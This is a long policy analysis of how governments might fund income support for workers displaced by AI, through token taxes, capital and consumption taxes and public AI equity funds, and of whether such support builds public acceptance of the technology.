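Governments usually borrow to pay for a surge in claims, as Britain did in the 1920s and the United States did in 2020. This works well when the surge ends. Three years of half-wage insurance at 10% unemployment would add about $1.9 trillion to the national debt, which the government could repay or let shrink relative to the economy. If unemployment stayed at 25%, the insurance would add nearly $16 trillion in ten years, before interest.

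The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. Faster growth would improve this forecast, so growth from AI might cover the cost of supporting the workers it displaces. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) tested how far growth would help in four scenarios.

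| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Fall in number of workers | Debt after 30 years, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | None | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None | 49 points lower |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 2% | About 49 points lower |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 6% | 49 points lower |

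In the last scenario, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the others, yet the debt falls no further than when the richest fifth gain from the smaller boost. This is because the government taxes capital more lightly than wages. Dynan and colleagues assume it would collect 15% of the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% of the income of the richest fifth. If the extra income went to both wages and capital and were taxed at the higher rate, the debt would be 94 points lower, which would leave it below today's level.

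The 15% is a rough estimate. It is the average of a rate of about 10% on ordinary new investment and 28% on existing assets and exceptional profits, lowered to allow for evasion. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Even the smaller improvements may not happen. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Congress has kept much of its spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain could be partly illusory. None of the scenarios includes the cost of new support for displaced workers. In the last one, about 10 million fewer people work, which is a far milder shock than 25% unemployment. Paying 10 million people half the average wage would cost about $380 billion a year.

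### Taxing capital or consumption

The simplest way to collect more from capital is to raise existing taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Zachary Liscow to raise the corporate and top income tax rates, and to stop heirs from escaping tax on gains made before they inherited. A wealth tax would reach fortunes that produce little taxable income, but it is unclear whether the US Constitution allows a federal one. Higher taxes on capital would discourage some saving and investment, and owners can move capital abroad.

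The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect AI to push capital's share of income close to 100%, according to Dynan and colleagues' summary of their work. They conclude that governments will rely increasingly on taxing consumption, and propose using the revenue to fund a universal basic income. A consumption tax collects nothing from profits that owners reinvest, so it discourages investment less than a tax on those profits. It also reaches fortunes that people made before the government began taxing them, provided they haven't yet spent the money.

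The drawback of a consumption tax is that it takes a smaller share of income from rich people, because they spend a small part of what they receive. An owner who makes $10 million and spends $1 million would owe $200,000 under a 20% consumption tax, compared with $2 million under a 20% income tax. Someone living on $12,000 of benefits would spend all of it, and even a 10% consumption tax would reduce what the benefits buy to about $10,900 worth of goods. Exempting a basic amount of spending would protect poor people but narrow the tax base.

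Growiec and colleagues instead favour taxing capital or sharing its ownership. They start from an economy in which machines need instructions from either people or AI. Once AI can do every essential task, instructions become plentiful, leaving the hardware that carries them out, such as computing power and robots, as the scarce input. The share of income going to the hardware's owners then rises towards 100%. Taxes on wages would raise almost nothing, and training people would not restore workers' share of income. The lasting remedies would be a basic income that is funded by taxing capital income and rises with it, or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone capital of their own.

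This follows if AI can replace people in every essential task. If some of those tasks still need people, workers will receive part of the gains through wages. Growiec and colleagues also deliberately leave out how savers and firms would respond, so their framework can't be used to determine how high a tax on capital could go before it reduced the investment that produces the income.

### Casar's token tax and Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

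Other proposals tax AI directly, usually by taxing tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process and that companies use to set their prices. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services. These rates would rise with unemployment once it exceeded 5%.

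The two calculations would give different results for a company that uses much of its own AI or gives it away. Suppose it sells $10 billion of AI services but processes tokens worth $20 billion at market prices. It would owe $400 million on the tokens and only $300 million on the revenue, so it would pay $400 million. (This follows PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, which describes the tax as covering all tokens processed. Casar's office refers to tokens sold.)

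The money would pay for jobs rather than benefits. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a new Work Protection Administration would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, schools and non-profit organisations to hire people for work such as building housing and caring for children and older people. The jobs would have to be for at least 30 hours a week with health insurance, and up to a fifth of the fund could go to training, according to PRIA. A graduate who can't find a first job could apply without any record of contributions.

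The tax would pay for few jobs at its starting rates. If taxable AI revenue were $200 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for about 86,000 jobs costing $70,000 each, or one for every 80 Americans now unemployed. A 3% tax could finance half-wage insurance at 10% unemployment only if taxable AI revenue reached about $21 trillion, which is more than the whole US payroll.

Supporters can reply that revenue would grow if AI replaced large numbers of workers, because firms would be buying much more AI. The tax rate would also go up, because it rises with unemployment. PRIA reports that the bill's unemployment measure includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs, so it would capture some of the joblessness that the usual unemployment rate misses. But the tax rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

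Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, would spread the tax more widely. He first proposed an AI Horizon Fund, with contributions from leading AI companies, in a September 2025 plan, *Kelly Releases AI for America*. A year later he introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would finance the fund by taxing the largest technology companies on AI and digital advertising. Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, reports that the fund would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits.

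The bill would also expand paid national service. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that this could give work experience to beginners whom AI is pushing out of work. Advertising is already a large business, so taxing it could raise money before AI revenue grows as large. But advertising has little connection with job loss, and advertisers could pay part of the tax through higher prices.

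Like Wyden's bill, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that tax bills, unlike most AI regulation, can use the budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

### Public funds that own AI companies

A government could also take part of the profits as a shareholder. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay by giving half of their equity to a national fund. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* cites Alaska's oil fund as a precedent. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that a seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the shares' votes to oppose decisions that might cause widespread job loss.

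Shares suit this purpose because they should gain value when payroll contributions fail. Companies would also find it harder to avoid paying. Dynan and colleagues explain that firms shift profits between countries to leave more for their shareholders, and the public would be one of those shareholders. A later Congress could cut a tax rate with a narrow majority but would face more obstacles to giving away a public shareholding.

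A fund would have to be very large to support everyone. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 5% a year would give each adult about $185 a year. Paying every adult $1,000 a month at the same payout rate would require a fund of about $65 trillion.

The government would also have to acquire the shares. If it borrowed to buy them, it would be betting that their returns would exceed the interest. If it waited until AI had succeeded, it would pay a price that already reflected the expected profits. Taking half of a company's equity would avoid that cost but could deter investors from backing the next company. The shares' voting rights create another conflict, because a board that used them to save jobs might reduce the dividends that unemployed people had come to depend on.

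Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest purchases, perhaps with an automatic trigger that increases them if capital's share of income passes a set level. The fund would then exist before AI's owners became rich enough to block it.

### Countries that import their AI

Most countries don't have a leading AI company to tax. Growiec and colleagues, whose framework includes foreign ownership, observe that profits going to foreigners have the same effect on inequality within a country as profits going to an AI that controls its own wealth, because no one in the country receives them in either case.

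If a British firm spends £15 million a year on staff and about a third of that goes to the government in tax, as is typical in rich countries, the Treasury receives £5 million. If the firm then replaces the staff with an AI service that costs £10 million a year from an American company, its profit rises by £5 million, on which it owes £1.25 million at Britain's 25% corporation tax rate. The £10 million fee counts as a business cost and leaves the country. The Treasury therefore loses £3.75 million a year and has more unemployed people to support.

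*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models this problem for a country like Britain. In its simulations, the most durable source of AI income is the licence fee paid to the foreign owner. Corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss this fee, and a wealth tax misses it too because the owner lives abroad. A tax on sales to customers in the country would reach it, as would a tax that the customer withholds when paying the fee. In the British example, a 10% withholding tax would recover £1 million of the lost £3.75 million.

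The simulations assume that these fees equal about an eighth of national output, so they can't predict how much a real country would lose. The basic point holds without that assumption, but taxing the fees would require other governments' cooperation, since tax treaties often limit withholding and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies' sales. The United States is home to many of the owners, so its problem is mainly how to share the profits domestically.

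### The AI Layoff Trap

Some economists want to tax automation even if the government doesn't need the money. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competition leads firms to replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves. Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce sales. A firm that dismisses workers keeps the whole saving on wages but bears only part of the lost sales, because its rivals bear the rest.

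In their model, N identical firms each decide what share of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves s, the difference between the wage w and the cost of the AI. Each further job is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace a share η of the wages that displaced workers lose. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w. The firm that automates the job loses only ℓ/N of its own sales, so each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. The firms' combined profits would be highest if each automated a share (s − ℓ)/k.

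In an example using some of the paper's illustrative values, the wage is 100, the AI costs 30, and there are seven firms. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost wages, so each automated job costs the industry 35 in sales. If k is 100, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. No firm has a reason to stop there alone, because it would lose the savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

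Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a universal basic income would raise living standards, but firms would automate just as much. The payment raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not a particular worker keeps their job, so a layoff still saves the firm as much and loses it as many sales. A tax on profits wouldn't change how much firms automate either, because the choice that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it.

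Payments that go only to displaced workers do reduce the harm. If benefits and new jobs replaced 80% of lost wages, each automated job would reduce the industry's sales by only 10. Firms would then automate 69% of their jobs, while the best level for them as a group would be 60%. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 9 because each layoff does less damage, even though firms lay off slightly more people. These payments would therefore do little to help a government keep people in their jobs.

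Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job can fully close the gap. In this example, the tax would have to be 30, which would double the cost of the AI. Casar's 3% rate would add 0.90.

Several of the model's assumptions make the trap look worse than it may be. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In reality they spend some and invest some, and building data centres creates sales for other firms. An extension lets owners spend, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With these numbers, if owners spend half their profits in the industry, firms automate 61% of their jobs instead of 65%, and the best level for them as a group is still 35%. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls. And firms' revenue, which the model measures in money, understates what customers gain when AI makes products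 cheaper.

In the model, nobody pays for the benefits, and this matters more for social insurance. If people who still have jobs fund the benefits through contributions, they have less to spend, and sales recover little or not at all. For sales to recover, the money would have to come from borrowing or from people who would have spent less of it than displaced workers do, such as wealthy shareholders. This strengthens the case for financing benefits from sources other than payroll.

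If firms were already in this trap, we would expect profits to fall in competitive industries with mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large enough for this effect to be visible. Their model is a good reason to ask who receives support and who pays for it, but it is too simple to use for setting a tax rate.

### Would an AI tax slow useful technology?

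A tax on tokens would raise the price of AI that helps a nurse spot an infection as well as AI that replaces the nurse, even though employment has held steady or risen in occupations where people use AI as an aid. Firms that buy AI could also pass the tax on to their customers. Under a value added tax, businesses avoid this problem by reclaiming the tax they pay on their purchases, which is one argument for a broad consumption tax instead.

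A tax on AI should do little damage at low rates. If an AI does for $30 what a worker does for $100, a 3% tax raises its cost to $30.90, which is too little to change a firm's decision to use it. But such low rates can't finance large benefits, and rates high enough to do so could make firms give up worthwhile uses of AI.

Supporters also argue that current taxes push firms towards machines. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the federal tax rate on new equipment is around 6%. Abolishing payroll taxes, by comparison, would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%. A firm might therefore choose a $90 machine over a worker who costs $100 with payroll taxes and $85 without them. Shifting taxes from payroll to capital would remove this bias without singling out AI. But it would weaken the link between contributions and benefits, which has helped protect social insurance from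 cuts.

### Would companies simply avoid it?

Critics of token taxes, whose arguments Wossnig collects, object that a token is only an accounting unit. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could halve the count without changing the service. Token prices have also fallen so fast that a fixed charge, such as a cent per thousand tokens, would soon be either ruinous or trivial. Casar's bill largely avoids both problems by taxing the tokens' value instead of their number.

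Foreign competition is harder to deal with. If only American companies paid the tax, their customers could switch to foreign ones. Taxing all sales to American customers, wherever the seller is based, would be fairer but would require foreign companies to cooperate. Faivre and Cen add that AI is now part of many ordinary products, so officials would have to decide, for example, how much of a search engine's revenue comes from AI.

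A business can also download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on its own computers, so no AI company makes a sale that can be taxed. Casar's bill would charge the business if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. Officials would have to decide why the firm had cut those costs, the same judgment that made trade adjustment assistance so inconsistent. A firm that stopped hiring would be especially hard to catch.

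ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for state legislatures, opposes taxes that single out AI and calls on Congress to prohibit them nationally. Ordinary taxes on profits, capital gains or consumption would be less exposed to such a ban and to disputes over what counts as AI. They would also still raise money if AI displaced few workers, or if the profits went to companies that use AI instead of those that sell it.

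## Whether income protection keeps public support for new technology

Taxes on AI or its owners could pay for lasting support only if voters kept backing them. Some supporters of a basic income think the benefits would also make AI more acceptable. Euronews (2024) reported the views of Guy Standing, who co-founded the Basic Income Earth Network, under the heading "Feeling secure makes people embrace technological change". But a benefit can be popular without having that effect, since people may strongly defend their unemployment insurance and still want to stop software that could put them out of work.

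### Why benefits for the poor may stay small

In 1998 the Swedish scholars Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that countries that concentrate benefits on the poor end up doing less for them, a pattern they called the paradox of redistribution. Middle-class taxpayers get little from a means-tested programme, so they have little reason to defend its budget. If they can draw benefits too, they may vote for a much larger budget. Suppose a country spends 2% of its national income on benefits and gives 80% of the money to the poorest third of its people. That third receives 1.6% of national income. If the country spends 6% and spreads the money evenly, the poorest third receives 2%.

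Korpi and Palme did not favour equal payments to everyone either. A flat benefit replaces little of a middle-class wage, so better-off people buy private cover and lose interest in the public scheme. They favoured combining earnings-related insurance with generous basic support for people who had not earned much.

Korpi and Palme compared 11 rich countries, mostly using data from 1985. The countries with broader programmes had larger social budgets and less poverty and inequality. But they lacked the data to test the political part of the argument, that the middle class sides with poorer people because both receive benefits.

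Later comparisons weakened the claim. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy found that the link between broad programmes and redistribution faded after 1985 and had disappeared by 2005. Denmark, for example, had begun to target more of its benefits without redistributing less. Across 25 rich countries in the early 2000s, the degree of targeting had little or no relation to how much a country redistributed.

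Jacques and Noël defended the original theory but measured universality differently from Korpi and Palme, who had judged how universal a system was by which income groups received the money. That depends partly on who lives in the country. A child benefit paid to every family looks targeted at the poor if poor families have more children. Jacques and Noël instead used the share of each country's benefits that was means-tested and the share of its social spending that was private. On this measure, more universal countries did spend more, and the higher spending accounted for their lower poverty.

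The evidence is weakest for the argument about class alliances. Surveys show similar divisions between classes whether or not a country relies on means tests. Broad programmes may be more popular simply because more people use them and people argue less about who deserves help.

Popularity also gives limited protection against cuts. Between 1990 and 2002, social insurance in 18 rich countries kept its value relative to wages slightly better than means-tested assistance did. But in nearly half of those countries, assistance kept its value better than at least one of the main insurance programmes. Governments are tempted to cut big programmes because doing so saves more money. Alaska's legislators cut a dividend that almost every voter receives. Including the middle class probably helps a scheme grow, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep its value.

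### The Danish and Swedish funds

Contributions can create a stronger attachment to a program than tax funding does, as the German anger over Hartz IV showed. A worker who has paid in for twenty years without claiming has received only a promise of support, but has a contribution record to point to, unlike a taxpayer who might one day qualify for assistance.

People can feel this way even when their contributions don't cover the cost. In Denmark and Sweden, workers choose whether to join an unemployment insurance fund, and unions founded most of these funds. Members pay a regular fee, but taxes have paid for much of the benefits. The subsidy keeps fees low enough to attract people with fairly safe jobs, who would otherwise have good reason to stay out.

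In January 2007 a new centre-right government in Sweden sharply raised the fees for unemployment insurance and abolished the tax relief on them. Workers in trades with high unemployment generally had to pay more. Roughly half a million people left the insurance funds over the next two years, and the share of employees in a union fell from 77% to 71%. When the financial crisis came in 2008, those who had not rejoined had no earnings-related insurance. The same coalition won the 2010 election and did not bring the fees back down until 2014. People who had left the funds had less reason to defend the scheme.

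In 2010 Denmark's government kept the fees but cut the maximum duration of benefits from four years to two and doubled the work needed to requalify, to a full year. It had expected a few thousand people a year to exhaust their benefits, but tens of thousands did, and unions campaigned against the change. The backlash led to a series of temporary extensions under the centre-left government that took office in 2011, and to a political agreement in 2015 that kept the two-year limit but let people extend their benefits by up to a year if they had taken short jobs.

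### Does compensation make job loss acceptable?

Denmark is also the favourite example of people who think security makes job loss easier to accept. Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, and unions tolerate this as long as the state provides generous benefits and help with finding new work. This arrangement is often called flexicurity.

But the order of events doesn't fit a simple exchange of benefits for easy dismissal. Danish unions recognised employers' right to manage their workforce in a national agreement in 1899, and the state began to subsidise unemployment funds in 1907. The unions also gained a strong position in bargaining over pay and conditions, and a worker who can find another job quickly has less to fear from dismissal. These factors could also explain Danish attitudes, so the case is only suggestive. It also concerns dismissal in general rather than new technology.

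American trade policy offers a closer test. The political scientist Yotam Margalit collected the 22,287 applications for trade adjustment assistance filed between 1996 and 2004, which covered about 2.1 million workers, and matched them with layoffs and votes in 3,111 counties. *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a Cambridge summary of his research, reports that President George W. Bush lost between 0.2 and 4 percentage points of the 2004 vote in the affected counties because jobs went overseas. That came to about 180,000 votes nationwide, or one for every 7.1 jobs lost to foreign competition. Because half the electorate had already opposed Bush in 2000 and had no support to withdraw, Margalit suggested that the true loss was closer to one vote for every 3.5 jobs.

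The loss was smaller where officials had approved the workers' claims. This is the best-known evidence that compensation reduces political anger, but officials did not approve claims at random, so the places that got help may have differed in other ways. And a voter who forgives the president may still oppose trade. Voters also reacted much less when their jobs went to competitors within the United States, so the reaction to AI could depend on whether people blame a foreign company, their own employer or nobody in particular.

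Slow payment may undo some of the benefit. The law gave officials 40 days to decide a trade assistance claim, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, studied the effect of delay on voting. They used the near-random assignment of claims to investigators, as Hyman had in his study of retraining. Some investigators were consistently slower, so some counties waited longer by chance. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, about 100 extra days of delay raised the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote by 2.8 points compared with 2008 and 3 points compared with 2012. Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, had campaigned against free trade.

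The effect was similar whether officials eventually approved the claims or rejected them. In surveys, union members in places with slower investigators also expressed less trust in government, but other residents did not. Balcazar and Lee think unions spread news of the delays.

Three points is a surprisingly large effect for slow claims processing. If the claims covered 1% of a county's voters, and all of them switched from the Democrats to the Republicans, that would add only one point to the Republican share, so the anger would have to spread well beyond the claimants. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it is a warning for any AI income-protection programme that has to investigate each layoff before paying.

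Compensation may influence politicians more than voters, so it can help a government pass a policy even if it changes few minds among the public. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2014) examined votes in Congress on eleven free trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. When expected trade assistance was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a vote in favour rose by more than three percentage points.

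The machine-breaking of 1830 and the Nazi gains after German austerity suggest that hardship can contribute to unrest, but neither shows that income support makes people welcome a new technology.

### What people worried about AI want

In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 27,000 people in 27 countries. About 35% thought an AI tool was likely or very likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The table compares their views on what governments should do about technological job loss with those of people who did not expect this. The figures are adjusted for differences in age, education, income and job security.

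| Policy | Support among people who fear AI will take their job | Support among other people |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots | About 60% | About 47% |
| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| More generous unemployment benefits | About half | Slightly less |
| Adult training | About 53% | More than 60% |

Fear of AI is more strongly associated with wanting to restrain the technology than with wanting better unemployment benefits. People who fear AI also tend to be less interested in training, perhaps because those who expect to lose their jobs soon want help before they could finish retraining.

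A comparison between countries fits less well with the idea that protection brings acceptance. In countries that spend more on social protection, people who feared AI were less keen to expand unemployment benefits or introduce a basic income, presumably because they already had more support. But they supported a robot tax just as much as people with the same fears elsewhere. If security made people relaxed about automation, we would expect less support for the tax. The comparison can't settle the matter, since countries differ in many ways and some people may want the tax only for its revenue.

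People generally see compensating workers and restraining technology as compatible. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner surveyed 1,035 Australians and found that those worried about displacement supported a basic income, taxes on technology companies and more training, but not limits on working hours.

Americans gave similarly mixed answers in June 2026, when Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 people to tick every policy they would ask politicians to adopt.

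| Policy | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits, including for young people who can't find a job | 36.3% |
| End tax breaks for data centres | 35.9% |
| Make student loan payments depend on having a job and income | 24.5% |
| Ban AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

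The margin of error is 3.1 points, so the first four are too close to rank. More than a third of respondents would drop work requirements for benefits, a change that would help graduates looking for a first job.

Few people want to ban AI, but many want it to slow down. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow and almost 75% wanted the government to act to prevent job losses. The same month, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. Only 13% said yes, while 74% said no, up from 69% in April 2025.

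People who expect to share in AI's gains are more positive about it. In a poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 55% of those who believed AI would benefit everyone economically were optimistic about its long-term impact, while 69% of those who doubted this were pessimistic. But people who already like AI may expect better things from it, so we can't conclude that sharing the gains would make the doubters more optimistic.

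### Experiments on political messages and AI use

Experiments are a better way to find out what changes people's minds. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement and others read none. In an optimistic version the politician promised to promote AI, in a pessimistic one to protect workers from it, and in a balanced one to do both.

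All participants then answered the question, "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" Among those who had read no statement, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, including higher unemployment benefits and a basic income, so even the pessimistic one did not create a special demand for income support.

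Participants could also say whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the statements. Among participants who read no statement, about 12% chose the petition to promote AI. Reading the balanced statement lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points. Among people willing to sign something, it also raised the share who chose the balanced petition by 6.1 points.

This experiment comes close to testing the bargain that supporters of income protection have in mind, and the result is mixed. A promise of AI with protection drew some people away from promoting AI alone, but it didn't increase the total number willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement described AI's possible harms as well as promising help, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the promise. Only about 3% of participants actually signed on the petition website, and 52% of those chose the balanced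 petition. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences.

For a cleaner test, researchers could promise guaranteed income support to one random group, tell another group nothing about it, and ask both whether AI companies should slow down. With about 1,500 people in each group, they could usually detect a fall from 66% to 61% in the share wanting a slowdown. But people may respond differently to a promise in a survey than they would after losing a job and starting to receive payments.

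People can become more positive about AI and more supportive of social protection at the same time, without one change causing the other. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those assigned to use generative AI became more positive about it and more supportive of progressive social policy, although they did not feel more at risk.

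### Work and a say in how firms use AI

A rival view is that people mainly want work and some influence over what happens to it. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans would rather the government guarantee work for people who lose their jobs than pay everyone a basic income. Fortune (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a Milken–Harris poll, in which workers supported free community college, notice of layoffs and wage insurance, which itself depends on taking a new job.

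There is good evidence that work provides more than income. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on groups including unemployed people, retirees and lottery winners. Losing a job lowers people's life satisfaction and harms their mental health more than the lost income can explain. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, conclude that a basic income would be valuable but far from sufficient.

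But their evidence doesn't imply that everyone needs a job. Retirees are generally satisfied with their lives if they chose to stop working. Unemployed people can also become happier when they reach retirement age and nobody expects them to look for work any longer, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. Part of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from not having chosen it and from failing to do what others expect. If AI displaced only some workers, those expectations would probably persist and harm the people without jobs.

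The opinion polls fit this. Chan and colleagues cite one in which 67% of Americans said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked registered voters how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI does more of the work. Many of the nearly 1,000 written answers mentioned care for others or skilled trades, and some questioned whether income should continue to depend mainly on work.

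*What is Work For?* (2026), based on surveys in Britain and the United States, finds that people who work mainly for money are the most anxious about AI overall, while those who value the community or status of work worry more about their own jobs. A benefit could replace a programmer's wage but not the colleagues or status lost with the job. The paper also finds that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

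Many people also feel they have no say in how AI develops. Quinnipiac University found that only 5% of Americans thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not, up from 37% a year earlier. According to Gallup (2026), 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. Income support paid for by AI companies would do little to reduce this distrust if the companies still made all the decisions.

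Unions are one way for workers to get a say. Golin and Rauh gave workers information about the risk that automation would take their jobs. The information made them more likely to say they would join a union for job protection, but had no effect on their plans to retrain or change occupation. Stating an intention in a survey doesn't create a functioning union, though. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that just under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and that the occupations most exposed to AI are the least unionised. Danish unions had both benefits and bargaining power, which is another reason not to credit the benefits alone for Danish attitudes.

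Workers who want a say over AI still need income support if they lose their jobs. A displaced analyst with a vote on how the old employer uses AI would still have a mortgage to pay. But because workers want that say, a government shouldn't expect income support to settle arguments about which jobs firms may automate, how quickly, and who decides.

### Protection for its own sake

Judging income protection by whether it makes people accept AI is also open to a moral objection, because people who lose their work need money whatever they think of the technology. Someone can draw benefits and campaign against AI without being ungrateful or inconsistent, just as a redundant miner could claim unemployment benefit and oppose the closure of the pit. People may also oppose AI because of surveillance, safety or the power of large companies, and unemployment benefits do not address those concerns.

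Income protection can have benefits besides public support for technology. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites research that links automation in American communities to more deaths from drug overdoses and suicide, especially where manufacturing is important. The link appeared weaker in places with more generous unemployment insurance, though this evidence is only suggestive. Preventing such deaths would justify the insurance even if recipients still wanted to stop AI.

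A government that used benefits mainly to buy consent would also have reason to give most to groups that could strike, riot or swing an election, rather than to the people who most needed help. It could stop once those groups became quiet, as Solinger believes China's government did with its laid-off workers. Young people who fail to find a first job could need help for years without becoming a political threat, because they are scattered and have no former workplace or union in common.

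Supporters of income protection can't ignore public opinion, because legislators have to renew the funding and voters can remove those legislators. But they need public support only for the scheme itself. Voters could back generous unemployment insurance for decades while still demanding strict limits on AI.
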